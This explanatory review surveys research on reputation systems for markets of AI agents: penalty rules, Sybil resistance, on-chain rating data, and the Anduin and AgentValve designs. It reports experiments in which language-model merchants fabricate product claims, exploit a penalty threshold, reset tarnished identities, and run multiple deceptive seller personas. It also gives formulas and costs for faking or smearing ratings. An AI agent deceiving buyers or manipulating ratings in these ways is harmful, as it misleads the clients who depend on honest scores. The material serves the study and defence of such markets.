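A challenge to a warrant works only if somebody can establish what the buyer received, which is often impossible for credence goods, such as a search for the cheapest fare. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a penalty designed for this case, in which the platform sees only how many customers complain.

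The merchants in the study are language models that write product listings, using data from 3,350 real brand catalogues. A merchant sees some of its product's true features and all of its rivals' claims, and it can add claims of its own. The researchers measure fabrication as the share of added claims that the product's full record does not support. The platform never sees that record. Some misled buyers don't complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake.

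The simplest penalty would lower a merchant's reputation in proportion to its complaints, but honest merchants get mistaken complaints too and would lose sales. A flat penalty would also be too lenient towards trusted merchants if buyers question their claims less and therefore complain less. Yang and colleagues' rule, called CARP, addresses both problems. Reputation runs from 0 to 1, recovers a little each round, and falls by

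penalty = c × (1 + λ × reputation) × (complaint rate − τ),

or by nothing if the complaint rate is below τ. The number c sets the overall severity, τ is the tolerated rate of complaints, and λ makes the penalty heavier for merchants with a high reputation. In their simulation, τ is about 7.5 percent and λ about 3.6.

Suppose c is 1. An honest merchant with a complaint rate of 5 percent receives no penalty. If 15 percent of customers complain about a merchant with a perfect reputation, the penalty is 4.6 × 0.075 = 0.345, or about 1.7 stars out of five. A merchant with half that reputation and the same complaint rate loses 0.21, or about one star. Penalizing merchants with better reputations more heavily may also help with a problem Gatta and colleagues identified, that a good reputation makes theft more tempting.

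The platform needs to know the rate of mistaken complaints. It can estimate this from the merchants with the fewest complaints, but only if nearly honest merchants are the largest group. In Yang and colleagues' own tests, merchants under competitive pressure fabricated most of their added claims even when instructed to be honest. To set λ, the platform also has to assume how much less often buyers complain about trusted merchants. A λ of 3.6 means that a misled customer of a top-rated merchant complains less than a quarter as often as a misled customer of a merchant with the worst rating.

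The tolerance protected honest merchants in the simulation. They kept all of their sales under CARP, compared with 96 percent under the Beta rule, 91 percent under a strong flat penalty and 89 percent under CARP without the tolerance. Combined harm to buyers and honest merchants was lower under CARP than under every other penalty on all four models tested. Some of this reduction in harm doesn't require merchants to become more honest, because those with low ratings sell to fewer people.

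A tolerance also lets merchants lie just enough to stay below it. When the researchers told the merchant models that such a limit existed and instructed them to exploit it, the models exceeded it, fabricating 47 to 77 percent of their added claims, and lost their reputations. A merchant that calculated perfectly could mislead about 2 percent of buyers without penalty, or 12.5 percent if mistaken complaints were four times as common. The rule fails altogether when misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones, as with inflated fares that clients never notice.

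### Incentive or wording?

On its own, the penalty barely changed what the merchants wrote. Yang and colleagues compared several groups over six rounds in thirty simulated markets. One group faced no penalty. Another faced the CARP penalty and, whenever its reputation had fallen, received a bland note asking it to review how it organised its listings. Both groups fabricated at about the same rate, although the merchants saw their star rating every round and their prompt said that sales depended on it.

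A third group of merchants faced CARP and received a different note after a fall in reputation. It said that the merchant's last listing change had lowered its score and sales, and that the merchant should reverse it. In the version that worked best, the note stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run. Compared with the rate among merchants that faced no penalty and got the bland note, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points on the open models Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and by 17 and 34 points on GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the note was removed after a merchant's reputation recovered, the merchant resumed lying.

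Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because the note never mentions honesty and merchants received it only after a loss. The merchants' stated reasons partly support this interpretation. Under the penalty, merchants blamed a fall in reputation or sales on one of their own claims in 62 to 80 percent of their explanations, and they rarely cited a rule about honesty.

But the note also tells merchants to undo their last change, and doing so makes the listing more honest. The bland note controls for being asked to reflect, but not for this instruction. The researchers also mention that a version of their note that appeared in every round made merchants honest even when lying carried no penalty, which suggests that the text can produce honesty without the penalty. Timing and phrasing both matter, since fabrication remained at around 50 percent when every prompt plainly explained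 that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales.

Text also affected how sellers behaved in the shop run by Lei and colleagues. In another experiment, they let sellers message each other and opened the conversation with bad news, such as higher platform fees, a price war or an urgent loan payment. In the market with ratings only, fraudulent sales dropped from 46 per run to between 7 and 10, although the researchers had expected the pressure to encourage fraud. The drop was larger than the one the deposit had produced, even though the payoffs had not changed. When sellers could message each other, the deposit reduced fraud almost to zero under two kinds of pressure but made no clear difference in the price war.

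In their gossip experiment, Zhu and colleagues changed the prompt along with the incentive. With gossip on, they told the donor that the recipient would publish a permanent message about its action for all future agents to see. With gossip off, they told it that nobody else would find out. The prompt also described the game as endless, but it stopped after each agent had made four decisions as a donor. The reasoning models did adjust to the incentives described in the prompt, so they weren't just obeying an instruction to be nice. But the experiment doesn't show that they would learn the value of a reputation from experience.

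Explaining the consequences of a bad rating in a booking agent's prompt may therefore not be enough. The principal's software may also have to instruct the agent to look for the cause each time its score drops.

### Other models and repeated experiments

When Ren and colleagues repeated the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with other models, cooperation also rose with reputation, from 10 to 95 percent for Qwen3 Plus and from 25 to 95 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together with the results from the eight models in the gossip experiment, this makes it fairly certain that reputation increases cooperation in simple games. The size of the increase is less certain, as the gap between 60 and 100 percent in the gossip results shows. There is less evidence from markets, where one study tested four models and the other tested only GPT-4o. None of the models in these experiments dates from 2026, and the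 results for reasoning models suggest that newer agents' cooperation may depend less on habit and more on calculation.

Two experiments from 2026 re-examine earlier results, though neither is an exact repetition by an independent team. Lei and colleagues designed their shop to repeat a 2025 experiment in which language models sold to human buyers. In both, sellers misrepresented their goods when ratings were the only safeguard, and deposits reduced the deception. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on human buyers, but Swapneel Mehta led the earlier experiment and also worked on the new one. Zhu and colleagues tested the broader claim that reputation sustains cooperation, using different games and no altruists, and reached the same conclusion as Ren and colleagues.

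### Sellers that start again

Agents keep the same names throughout the two studies of cooperation, and merchants can't reset their reputations under CARP. Only Lei and colleagues let agents escape a bad record. From a certain round onward, their sellers could wipe their ratings and return to the market. In the ratings-only market, sellers did this about 10.6 times per run, or roughly once per seller.

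The sellers seem to have gained nothing from wiping their records. The buyers bought every unit regardless of ratings, and the instructions allowed a seller only one action per round, so wiping the record apparently meant giving up a round of sales. A model that calculated its income would have kept the bad ratings. The sellers may have trusted the prompt's hint that ratings attract buyers, or they may have wiped their records just because the prompt offered the option.

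Lei and colleagues also asked every seller in every round whether it would reset its identity, and 63 percent of the answers were yes. But they first told each seller, truthfully or not, that it had collected many negative reviews through fraud. When asked to imagine a final round after which their reputation would disappear, all of the sellers said they would switch to low quality. These answers show that GPT-4o can recognise such opportunities, but they are weak evidence of how often it would take them.

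Sellers could wipe their records with or without the deposit, and buyers never avoided a seller because its name was new. The shop therefore doesn't test Friedman and Resnick's prediction that free new names undermine cooperation unless newcomers start at a disadvantage. A test would have to compare sellers that can change their names with sellers that can't, and give buyers too little money to buy everything, so that a bad record reduces a seller's sales.

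## How easily can agent ratings be faked?

Sellers in the shop run by Lei and colleagues could wipe a bad record but couldn't write their own reviews. In an open registry, a principal can do both. It can use other identities to praise its own agent or give rivals bad ratings. It can also trade good ratings with another principal, so that each agent's praise comes from someone other than its owner. Or it can build a good record honestly on small jobs and then cheat on a large one.

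*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru) classifies attacks by the part of the system they exploit. Self-praise, smears and traded ratings all put false information into the registry. An agent that completes many small jobs honestly and then cheats on a large one needs no false ratings. It exploits an aggregation rule that counts all jobs equally. Suppose a booking agent honestly completes forty fare searches at 32 cents each, then takes €900 for a trip and books nothing. With forty good ratings and one bad one, it scores 0.953 under the Beta rule, still higher than B's 0.896.

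### Cheating when every rating is honest

In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) tested five published trust systems against sellers that planned their cheating. The sellers were simple programs that long predate language-model agents. In each simulation, 100 buyers could choose among 750 sellers for 1,000 days. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third used the cheating strategy being tested.

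All sellers charged the same price for the same product, and honest sellers kept a quarter of that price as profit. A cheat delivered nothing and kept the full price, so it needed only a quarter of an honest seller's sales to earn as much. Buyers found out whether they had been cheated 14 days after paying, and they always reported the truth.

The table shows the attackers' profit as a percentage of an honest seller's profit for three of the systems. Basic Trunits is Kerr and Cohen's own design, in which a seller must cover each sale with trust units and loses them if it cheats.

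| Strategy | Beta rule | TRAVOS | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat at random half the time | 63% | 58% | 0% |
| Honest on small sales, cheat on large ones | 126% | 225% | 35% |
| Honest for 45 days, cheat for 15, change name | 59% | 74% | 101% |
| Cheat from the start, then change name | 229% | 310% | 292% |
| Sell honestly through many accounts | 307% | 318% | 521% |
| All the planned cheating strategies at once | 288% | 613% | 578% |

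These three systems made random cheating unprofitable, and designers often test their systems only against that kind of cheating. Cheating from the start and then changing names was far more profitable. The Beta rule gives an unknown seller a score of 0.5, higher than the score of a seller with mostly bad ratings, so a cheat gains by starting again under a new name. These attackers also advertised every product, including ones they couldn't supply, which made buyers less likely to find an honest seller. Because the attackers changed names, buyers' warnings to each other soon referred to abandoned accounts. Basic Trunits failed against this attack because it gave every newcomer some trust units.

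An attacker can also profit without cheating any buyer. If two unknown sellers offer the same product through one account each, they have an even chance of making the sale, but if one of them uses nine accounts, its chance rises to 90 percent. Sellers that used this tactic delivered every order and earned three to five times as much as honest sellers with one account each. The principal of an AI agent can register many copies of the same software just as easily, and a client may mistake the copies for competing agents.

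TRAVOS did worse than the Beta rule against every planned strategy in the table, although its designers built it to handle inaccurate reports. All the buyers in the simulation were honest, so TRAVOS's caution delayed useful warnings. Kerr and Cohen also suspect that TRAVOS buyers reacted slowly when a familiar seller turned dishonest, because they relied on their own experience once they had enough of it.

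The attackers didn't need to know which system the market used, because they could open several accounts and try a different strategy with each. The accounts that failed sat idle, while the others made sales.

Some features of the simulation favoured the attackers. In most tests two thirds of the sellers were dishonest, new accounts were free, and sellers could accept unlimited orders. But Kerr and Cohen chose the attackers' settings by guesswork and did not try to improve them. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) later proved that agents can indefinitely exploit several trust models, including FIRE, by alternating between cooperation and cheating in cycles of the right length. No fixed cycle worked forever against another model, AER.

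### Ratings on different scales

In the blockchain registries for AI agents, reviewers can also lie. Xiong and colleagues examined the roughly 155,000 feedback records in the ERC-8004 registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. These records covered about a fifth of the 173,000 registered agents.

They set four conditions for a score that clients can trust. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, no one must be able to move the score at will with a few false ratings, each rating must come from a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than it earns. They conclude that the registry meets none of the four.

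The registry stores ratings but no official score. According to the standard, averaging everyone's ratings invites Sybil attacks, so software that requests an average must specify whose ratings to include. The standard's designers expected other services to work out which reviewers are credible. Xiong and colleagues found that no such services exist yet, so they mostly examined the plain average of all ratings, the least cautious way to read the registry.

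Ratings with the same label can use different scales. Under the label "review" on Ethereum, half of the values lie between 4 and 86, with a median of 4. Some reviewers evidently gave marks out of five and others out of a hundred. An agent with a perfect 5 from one client and a 90 from another would average 47.5. Reviewers also used the label "reachable" for both yes-or-no answers, recorded as 1 or 0, and scores.

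On Base, 764 values exceed 100, and 730 of these record revenue. If a client takes a plain average of nine quality ratings of 80 and one entry for $1,650 of revenue, the result is 237, even though nobody has tried to cheat. Without an agreed unit for each label, the client can't tell an unusual measurement from an attack.

### How many false ratings it takes

The registry accepts any value between −10^38 and 10^38, so one entry can move an average to whatever level an attacker wants. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the attacker can bring the average to τ with a single rating of

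v = (n + 1) × τ − n × m.

If an agent has ten ratings averaging 80, an eleventh rating of 190 raises the average to 90, and one of −800 lowers it to zero. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have lowered its average to zero. A longer record gives almost no protection, because the attacker only has to enter a larger number.

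Client software can block this attack by limiting ratings to a fixed range, say 0 to 100. An attacker then needs more ratings. After k ratings at the maximum value, v_max, the average is (n × m + k × v_max)/(n + k). Setting this equal to τ and solving for k gives

k = n × (τ − m)/(v_max − τ), rounded up.

If ten ratings average 80, the attacker needs 10 × (90 − 80)/(100 − 90) = 10 perfect ratings to reach 90. Reaching 95 takes 30 perfect ratings, because each one is only five points above the target. The number needed grows in proportion to the number of existing ratings, so an agent with 200 ratings averaging 80 would need 200 perfect ones to reach 90.

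Smearing a rival takes fewer ratings than promoting one's own agent, so a principal that wants to overtake a highly rated competitor may find it easier to attack the competitor. If ten ratings average 90, two ratings of zero pull the average down to 75. A zero moves the average more than a perfect rating does because it is much further from 90.

Most agents in the registry have so few ratings that their scores are easy to raise. Rated agents average between two and seven ratings each, depending on the chain. Xiong and colleagues calculated how many perfect ratings an agent would need to reach a score of 90, using ratings that seemed to be on a 0-to-100 scale. On every chain, the median agent needed only one, and between 68 and 88 percent of agents needed five or fewer.

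### Ratings without a job

Clients may attach proof of payment or a reference to a task, but hardly any do. Xiong and colleagues found neither in 98.7 percent of the records on Ethereum, 99.3 percent on Base and all of those on BNB Smart Chain.

Some reviewers might have paid for a service and not mentioned it. To check this, the researchers looked for reviewers on Base who had ever sent a payment of the type that x402 uses for USDC, the stablecoin used for most x402 payments. Only 6.2 percent had done so, and they wrote 5.1 percent of the feedback. These reviewers may not have paid the agents they rated, because the test counted payments to anyone.

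The remaining ratings need not all be false. A client can use a free service, pay by ordinary transfer, or pay from one wallet and write the rating from another. Many records also come from tests rather than purchases. In Liu's sample of early Ethereum agents, one address wrote two thirds of the feedback and rated 576 agents, which Liu attributes to automated monitoring. A program doesn't need to hire an agent to check whether it responds, but a response is weak evidence that the agent can book a hotel.

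### The price of a false rating

The median fee for writing one rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The median agent needs only one perfect rating to reach 90, so these are also the median costs of getting an agent to that threshold.

Promoting a better-known agent costs more, but still very little. Based on the earlier figures, booking agent B would need 67 false five-star ratings to gain a tenth of a star. At the median fees, they would cost 18 cents on Base, 28 cents on BNB Smart Chain or $3.69 on Ethereum. By the earlier estimate, a tenth of a star could be worth at least €540 a month.

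Attackers don't always need many wallets, because the registry lets one address rate the same agent repeatedly. On Base, one reviewer rated a single agent 1,181 times.

Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of an attack with the x402 payments that agents on Base received. Among agents whose payments they could trace, the median was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74, so the median agent had received 259 times the cost of one false rating. They left out payments through escrow and payments to wallets that several agents share, so some agents received more than these figures show. But an attacker who changes an agent's score gains only the business that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, not the agent's total income. For an agent with $0.70 of revenue, that gain may be a few cents or nothing. The comparison shows that the fee is too low to deter manipulation once agents earn a lot of money, but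 not that manipulating the typical agent's score is worth the effort today.

### Who wrote the ratings

An owner can get around the registry's ban on rating their own agent by funding a new wallet and posting the rating from it. Xiong and colleagues tried to detect this by tracing who first funded each reviewer's wallet. If A first funded B and B first funded C, they traced both B and C back to A. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source, including matches across blockchains, as likely members of a coordinated group.

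They then removed the flagged feedback and recalculated every agent's score.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with any flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

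Some of the flagged groups look very much like automated campaigns. On Ethereum, nine reviewers wrote 90 ratings for three agents, and 89 percent of the ratings were 100. On BNB Smart Chain, a group of 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all feedback on that chain. The group gave a score of 70 in 73 percent of its ratings and posted 6,295 ratings in its busiest 24 hours.

But a shared source of funds doesn't prove that reviewers work together. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from one wallet, so two strangers can have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues excluded funding by smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, but they don't describe excluding exchanges. Tracing funds back through several wallets increases the risk of linking strangers, because distant connections can also lead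 to an exchange.

Platforms could create the same false link. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with a platform called Nookplot had registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses. If such a platform also gives new users a little currency to cover fees, the method would treat all its users as one group. A company that monitors agents from several wallets would also be flagged, even if its reports were all accurate.

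The study's payment data give another reason for caution. On Base, 770 records included a proof of payment, and Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6 percent of them, the same share as among records with no proof. They conclude that the proofs mean nothing, because the registry never checks them. But they also traced 668 of these proofs to real payments into the escrow account of an agent marketplace, so roughly 600 of the flagged ratings must refer to real payments. An attacker could have copied another client's payment details, or hired its own agent and recovered most of the money. However, some of these reviewers may have been paying customers whose wallets had the same funder.

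The method can also miss attackers. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets, and each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents. All but one of the wallets made no transactions after that. The funding rule alone would have missed this group, but the researchers found it by investigating contract-funded wallets separately. An attacker who funded each wallet from a different exchange would be even harder to find.

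Applying the rule to ordinary wallets that never rated an agent could give an estimate of its error rate. If half of those wallets also shared a first funder, then finding the same among 59 or 74 percent of reviewers would be much weaker evidence of faking. Xiong and colleagues report no such comparison. The percentages of flagged reviewers are best read as rough estimates that may be much too high, especially on Base, where they cover almost 2,800 reviewers whose behaviour the researchers could not examine individually. The evidence for BNB Smart Chain is stronger because so much of its feedback came from one group with an obviously repetitive pattern.

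### Who benefits?

On Ethereum, the flagged ratings often promoted agents. When an agent also had other feedback, the flagged ratings raised its average by a median of 11 points, or 16 points for agents that listed a working service. Agents with services were also the most likely to have flagged ratings. Xiong and colleagues infer that attackers concentrated on the agents clients were most likely to hire.

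The other chains don't fit this explanation as well. The flagged ratings lowered scores by a median of 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed them on Base. The drop could come from smears or from software that gives nearly everyone a 70. On Base, 41 percent of the rated agents had no description file, and almost all of these had flagged ratings. Clients couldn't have learned what such an agent did or where to contact it, so fake praise could hardly have brought it any customers.

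Xiong and colleagues didn't measure whether the manipulation harmed buyers. To do so, they would have needed to know which clients consulted the scores, whom they hired as a result and how the work turned out. The small payments and many inactive agents suggest that losses have been modest so far.

### One agent behind many sellers

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) measured losses to buyers in a simulated market. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. A single language-model agent controlled three, six or nine of the sellers. It sold only cars in poor condition but described them as being in better condition, and it wrote in a different style for each seller, such as formal, casual or technical.

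Each buyer saw up to five listings per round and could buy at most one car. The listings showed each seller's reputation but not its name. After a purchase, the buyer could vote the seller up or down, depending on whether the description had been accurate. A seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When a dishonest seller's reputation fell below 0.3, the agent controlling it replaced it with a new seller, which started at 0.8, compared with 0.5 under the Beta rule.

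The dishonest agent never rated itself, so this experiment tested false descriptions and new identities rather than false reviews. All sellers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and Karten and colleagues tested buyers from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families. When three of the twelve sellers were dishonest, the dishonest agent took less than 5 percent of total revenue from buyers of any family. When nine were dishonest, it took between 10 and 17 percent. The buyers avoided many of the bad cars but also bought less, and bids fell from about ten per round to six. Some of this drop is expected, because only three honest sellers remained.

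Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations, while dishonest ones fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Buyers could have avoided much of the fraud by insisting on a high score, but they didn't use the difference consistently. The dishonest sellers didn't need to fake any votes to keep making sales.

Karten and colleagues first gave the buyers a prompt called the Skeptical Guardian. It contains typical prices for each quality of car, a warning that some sellers lie, and an instruction to weigh the description, the seller's reputation and the buyer's own past purchases. With six dishonest sellers and Gemini buyers, the prompt cut the deceptive agent's share of revenue by about 30 percent without much loss of trade. Buyers, who had been losing heavily on their purchases, came close to breaking even. Much of the benefit may come from the price list, and a client in a real market would need a source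 for those prices.

The researchers then trained a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by letting it buy cars in simulated markets and rewarding it for detecting fraud, getting good value and keeping the market healthy. As it improved, they raised the number of dishonest sellers from three to about seven. With training, its detection rate rose from 88 to 92 percent, and it bought from dishonest sellers 11 percent of the time.

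This is a small gain, although the model achieved it while the task was getting harder. Karten and colleagues also don't explain exactly how they calculated detection. If detection means declining a fraudulent listing, a buyer that picked one of five listings at random would score 80 percent. The trained model ranks first among 20 on the paper's overall score, but this doesn't show that it is better than the others at spotting fraud. The score also covers price stability and profit, and the researchers calculated it for settings from a separate market in which sellers undercut each other.

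During training, the model faced opponents that did not learn. A real operator of fake sellers could watch which listings buyers rejected and change its descriptions and prices accordingly. Karten and colleagues leave open how well the trained buyer would do against an opponent that adapts this way.

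## Can a rating system withstand fake identities?

Xiong and colleagues looked for fake reviewers after the ratings had appeared and had to guess which wallets belonged together. A market wouldn't need to find the fakes if its scoring rule gave an attacker no benefit from extra identities. Cheng and Friedman (2005) showed in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no useful rule can achieve this if it treats all identities alike. Rules that start from one client's own dealings can achieve it, but two clients may then see different scores for the same provider.

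### Why a shared score can always be faked

Theorists call a scoring rule symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on the names attached to them. The plain average, the Beta rule and the standard version of AgentRank-UC are all symmetric. A simple attack defeats every such rule. Suppose B has the best score of the four booking agents, and D's principal wants a provider that ranks as high as B.

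1. D's principal creates a fake twin for every booking agent and every client in the registry.
2. The fake clients rate the fake booking agents exactly as the real clients rated the real ones.
3. The registry now has two halves that differ only in their names, so a symmetric rule must give B and its twin the same score.

D's principal now owns a provider that ties for first place. The attack takes 212 false ratings, which would cost about 57 cents on Base at the median fee. The attack fails only if the rule gives everybody the same score, but then clients can't use the scores to choose a provider. In the lecture slides *Network Economics*, Loiseau (2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric rule is safe even if the attacker can add only one identity.

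### Scores that start from the client

The travel agent can tell the two halves apart because it knows which identity is its own and has never dealt with anybody in the fake half. If trust can spread only outward from the travel agent along real dealings, none of it reaches the twins.

One rule of this kind, maximum flow, models trust as a network of water pipes. Each agent's trust in another is a pipe of a certain width, and a provider's score is the most water that can flow to it from the client. Attackers can connect their own identities with pipes as wide as they like, but the water must first pass through the pipes from honest agents to the attackers.

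According to Loiseau, extra identities can't raise an attacker's own score under maximum flow, but they can improve its rank by lowering a rival's score. Suppose the travel agent trusts A with 5 and B with 2, and A trusts B with 4. B scores 6, including 4 through A, and ranks above A, which scores 5. If A moves its endorsement of B to a new identity that nobody trusts, B's score falls to 2 and A ranks above B. PathRank, which ranks agents by the shortest chain of trust from the client, resists this trick too. A provider whose shortest chain runs through A already ranks below A, so A gains nothing by cutting that chain.

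*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes maximum flow as safe for ranks as well, which the example contradicts. The paper also points out a more serious gap, that limiting each identity's score does not limit the total. An attacker that has earned trust of 10 from honest agents can place a hundred fake identities behind itself, each of which also scores 10. A client that checks them one at a time might entrust 10 to each, or 1,000 altogether.

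Some rules that start from the client are also vulnerable to extra identities. Stannat and colleagues mention a personalised version of PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, that an attacker can exploit by adding one identity and having the two identities rate each other very highly. In the EigenTrust example, the colluding agents M and N retained trust in the same way, even with a pre-trusted member.

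### Anduin: ratings from payments

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, apply maximum flow to payments made through x402. They wrote the paper at Circle, which issues USDC and so has an interest in the growth of such payments. Anduin uses no opinions and treats every payment as a sign of trust. To rate an unfamiliar provider, it looks for three-link paths. Each runs from the client to a provider the client already pays, then to another client of that provider, and finally to the unfamiliar provider, which the other client has also paid.

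Suppose the travel agent has paid a map service $4 and is considering agent A for a booking. A tour operator's agent has paid the map service $8 and A $8. A student's agent has paid the map service $1 and A $1. Ramji and colleagues offer three formulas, each of which gives A a different score.

- Maximum flow gives 4. All the trust has to leave the travel agent through its $4 link to the map service, so nothing wider further along can help.
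- Summation flow gives 5. It calculates the flow through each of the other clients separately and adds the results. The tour operator's path carries 4, because the travel agent's own link is the narrowest, and the student's path carries 1.
- Amplified flow gives 8. It multiplies the travel agent's link by the number of clients who have paid both the map service and A, which widens it from 4 to 8. The tour operator's path can then carry the full 8.

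Ramji and colleagues added the two looser formulas because plain maximum flow often gives candidates the same score. In their tests, this happened for 78 percent of clients, because many providers reached the highest score that the client's past spending allowed.

Under any of the three formulas, an attacker has to spend money to fake a score. Suppose it wants its own booking agent to overtake A's amplified score of 8. Its fake clients can pay its booking agent any amount, because the money comes straight back to the attacker, less a transaction fee. But a path exists only if the fake client has also paid the map service, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Since a path carries no more than the smallest payment along it, the faked score can't exceed the total that the attacker's identities have paid to outsiders. Adding identities only splits this total into smaller parts. Three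 fake clients that each pay $3 to the map service and $3 to the attacker's booking agent would produce a score of 9 and cost the attacker $9 plus fees.

A simpler rule, collaborative filtering, counts the clients who have paid both the map service and the candidate. A has two such clients. Three fake clients could put a rival ahead of A by each paying one cent to the map service and one cent to the rival, at a total cost of about 13 cents with the average x402 fee of 1.7 cents.

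The proof holds only if the attacker owns none of the providers the client already pays. If the attacker owned the map service, three fake clients could each pay it $4, pay the attacker's booking agent another $4, and hand all the money back. This would cost about ten cents in fees and give the booking agent a score of 12 under summation or amplified flow. Only plain maximum flow would hold the score at 4. An attacker could become one of the client's paid providers by first selling the travel agent something useful and cheap.

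The proof also doesn't cover attackers that have served honest clients. Ramji and colleagues reason that a payment from an honest client reflects genuine service. But a booking agent that does forty honest fare searches before it steals €900 has earned real paths from those forty payments. Anduin would also count the stolen €900 in the agent's favour, because it is a payment too.

### Accuracy and attack cost

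Ramji and colleagues collected data on 66 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million, which about 163,000 clients made to 50,000 providers between March and August 2026. The median payment was one cent. They computed scores from the 90 days before 21 June and compared them with what clients did in the following 30 days.

Of the 136,646 clients that had paid somebody in the 90 days, only 3,656 made another payment in the next 30 days. Of these, 813 tried a provider that was new to them and had at least two earlier clients. For each of the 813, the researchers used every rule to rank the available candidates, 381 on average, and checked whether the provider that the client actually paid next came first. They also calculated the minimum an attacker would have to spend to put its own provider at the top of all 813 lists, or among the first ten on each.

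| Rule | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-ten place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall popularity | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Spending by clients who share a provider | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Summation flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

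Amplified flow was about as accurate as collaborative filtering, which got roughly three more of the 813 clients right, but amplified flow cost 23 times as much to manipulate. The paper's headline accuracy of 23.6 percent comes from a version that dampens large payments, whereas its attack costs apply to the version in the table. Anduin therefore protects much better against manipulation, but it doesn't predict better than the simple rule.

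The protection is also uneven. The $8,259 is 20 percent of the $41,331 that the 813 clients spent in the 90 days, but one client accounted for $12,612 of that spending. An attacker could reach the top of that client's list for $291, and would recover the money if its provider then took 2.3 percent of what the client had spent. The attacker's payments also buy services from the known providers, so it loses less if it can use or resell them. If clients consider ten candidates instead of taking the first, amplified flow is only about eleven times as expensive to attack as collaborative filtering.

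Accuracy here means predicting the next purchase. A payment shows that a client chose a provider, but not whether the client was satisfied with the service. About half of the client-provider pairs in the data had only one payment. Some of those clients needed only one job, and others may have left because the work was bad, but Anduin can't distinguish the two groups. The 813 test clients are also less than 1% of the clients in the 90-day sample, and clients that keep buying may choose differently from the rest.

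A variant that counts the days on which a client paid a provider, rather than the dollars paid, ranked the right provider first for 25.5 percent of clients. It gives more weight to repeat business, which is probably a better sign of satisfaction. An attacker would have to wait as well as pay. Ramji and colleagues left this variant out of their main cost comparison because they couldn't put a price on the waiting.

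### AgentValve: a limit on the money at risk

Anduin makes a high score expensive to fake, but it doesn't limit how much a client pays a provider on the strength of that score. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, take the opposite approach and cap the payments. Each agent's trust in another is an amount of money, called the capacity of the link between them. A payment goes through as follows:

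1. The client finds one or more paths of trust to the provider with enough free capacity for the whole payment.
2. A program on the blockchain checks the paths, passes the money to the provider and reserves the same amount of capacity on every link.
3. The client rates the job. A good rating frees the capacity and adds a direct link from client to provider, as large as the payment. A neutral rating, or none before the deadline, only frees the capacity. A bad rating destroys it permanently.

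The provider receives the client's money at once, so a bad rating doesn't return it. AgentValve instead limits the total that honest clients can have at risk with an attacker's group at any moment. If the links from honest agents to the group add up to €20, that total can't exceed €20. A hundred fake identities have to share this limit, because capacity reserved for one is unavailable to the others. This closes the gap that Stannat and colleagues found in separate scores.

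Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with up to 10,000 fake identities, and it held. Two comparison policies, which let payments grow with the number or value of good ratings, put 10,000 times as much money at risk. Both results follow from the formulas, so the test shows that the software works as designed but provides little evidence about real attackers.

The cap does help against a thief that behaves well at first. After forty honest fare searches at 32 cents each, the booking agent has €12.80 of capacity plus its starting allowance, so it can't receive €900 from an honest client, however good its ratings are. The starting allowance comes from agents called TrustRoots, which the system's designers choose and assume to be honest. A new provider buys its allowance with a non-refundable fee of the same amount, so a thief must pay €10 before it can steal €10.

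But the cap applies only at any given moment, not over a provider's whole history. If a booking agent inflates its fares and the clients never notice, they leave good ratings, and each one raises the cap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that clients who discover a failure only after the deadline can lose money repeatedly. A later deadline would help these clients but tie up capacity for longer.

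### Destroying trust with bad ratings

Because a bad rating destroys capacity, attackers can use ratings to damage links between honest agents. Suppose an attacker pays an honest agent $1 and rates it well, creating a $1 link from the attacker to that agent. The attacker then sends another $1 along the link, through a chain of honest agents, to a provider it owns, and gives the job a bad rating. Every link on the way loses $1 of capacity, and the attacker gets its second dollar back.

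AgentValve limits this damage by capping the length of paths. If a path can have up to six links, at most four of them join two honest agents in this attack, so the attacker can destroy at most $4 of honest capacity for each $1 it paid at the start. Zhang and colleagues prove a looser general limit, which would be $5 in this case. In a network they derived from Ethereum transactions, the average damage peaked at $3.60 per dollar, with paths of up to eight links. The attacker's true cost may be lower, because the limit ignores refunds and the value of services the attacker received.

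An attacker can also block capacity without destroying it by making a payment, leaving no rating until the deadline passes, and repeating this. Honest clients can't use the reserved links in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues discuss several possible remedies but leave this problem to future work.

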